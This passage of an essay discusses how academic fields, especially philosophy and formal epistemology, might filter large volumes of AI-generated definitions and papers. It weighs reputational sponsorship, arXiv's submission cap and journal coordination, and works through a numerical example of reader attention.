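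Someone who publishes a bad definition may find that colleagues take their next one less seriously, so they have a reason to check it before publishing. A language model has no such reason, although the company that made it might. Sponsors can put their own reputations at risk, but this is a useful signal only if they sponsor work rarely. If someone sponsors a hundred definitions and three turn out well, people may remember only those three. This is a good argument for Eva and colleagues' suggested limit of one paper a year.

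There were also few competing definitions of common knowledge early on, so researchers could compare them all and work out how they were related. If AI systems proposed a hundred definitions of agency in a day, people who chose different ones could not use each other's theorems. A sponsor can't prevent this, because other people will sponsor other definitions. AI systems could reduce the problem by working out which definitions are equivalent, which might leave a few groups to choose among instead of a hundred proposals.

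Finally, the successful frameworks were visibly useful. Aumann used his to prove a theorem about disagreement, and Halpern and Moses used theirs to explain why the generals could not coordinate. This advantage depends least on who the author is. If an AI system's definition of deception helped engineers catch misleading chatbots they had been missing, other engineers would have a reason to try it even if no journal would publish it. Philosophers might still object that it defined something other than deception.

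### Too many proposals to read

Readers' attention is already scarce. In October 2026 arXiv, the server where many researchers post their papers, limited each person to two submissions a month, which its staff called a stopgap. According to the announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions rose again in October, to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education.

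Philosophy journals have the same problem on a smaller scale. Strohmaier says they receive significant numbers of AI-generated papers of dubious quality, though he also expects AI systems to drive a significant part of good philosophical research in future. If he is right on both counts, there will be more good work, but it will be harder to find among the weak papers.

Suppose, for example, that people propose 40 formal frameworks a year, that 4 of them are good, and that researchers have time to study 20. If they choose at random, they will study 2 good ones on average. Now suppose that AI systems add another 960, of which 12 are good. There are four times as many good frameworks, but they are only 16 out of 1,000, so researchers who choose 20 at random will study an average of 0.32 good ones and will usually find none.

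In that situation, it would be sensible to ignore AI systems' frameworks altogether, which would bring the average back to 2. This is a numerical example of Schwitzgebel's argument that authorship is worth knowing when there is no time to read everything. But ignoring these frameworks would also mean missing all 12 of the good ones.

| What researchers choose from | Frameworks | Good ones | Good ones among the 20 they study |
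|---|---|---|---|
| People's proposals only | 40 | 4 | 2 |
| Everything | 1,000 | 16 | 0.32 |
| People's proposals and 20 with sponsors | 60 | 9 | 3 |

The last row assumes that sponsors put forward 20 of the AI systems' frameworks, 5 of them good. Researchers then do better than they would by ignoring AI. The benefit comes from the sponsors' judgment, and sponsors have to spend time studying frameworks they end up rejecting. If only 1 of their 20 choices were good, researchers would find fewer than 2 good frameworks and be better off without the sponsors.

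arXiv's limit works in a similar way, because someone with a hundred AI-generated definitions has to choose two of them each month. But it does not require anyone to choose well, and it does not limit how many people submit. A framework can also get attention without competing for readers in this way if it solves a problem that people already have, since they will then come looking for it.

Editors of journals including *Mind*, *Noûs*, *Ethics* and *Philosophy & Public Affairs* plan to discuss a common response to AI at New York University in April 2027 (Weinberg 2026, *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*). In a comment on Weinberg's post, Easwaran doubts that such a large and varied profession can or should agree on a common response, and would prefer smaller communities to try different rules. For example, formal epistemologists could accept definitions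 from AI systems if a sponsor vouched for them and a proof checker had verified the theorems, while ethics journals continued to publish only work written by people.
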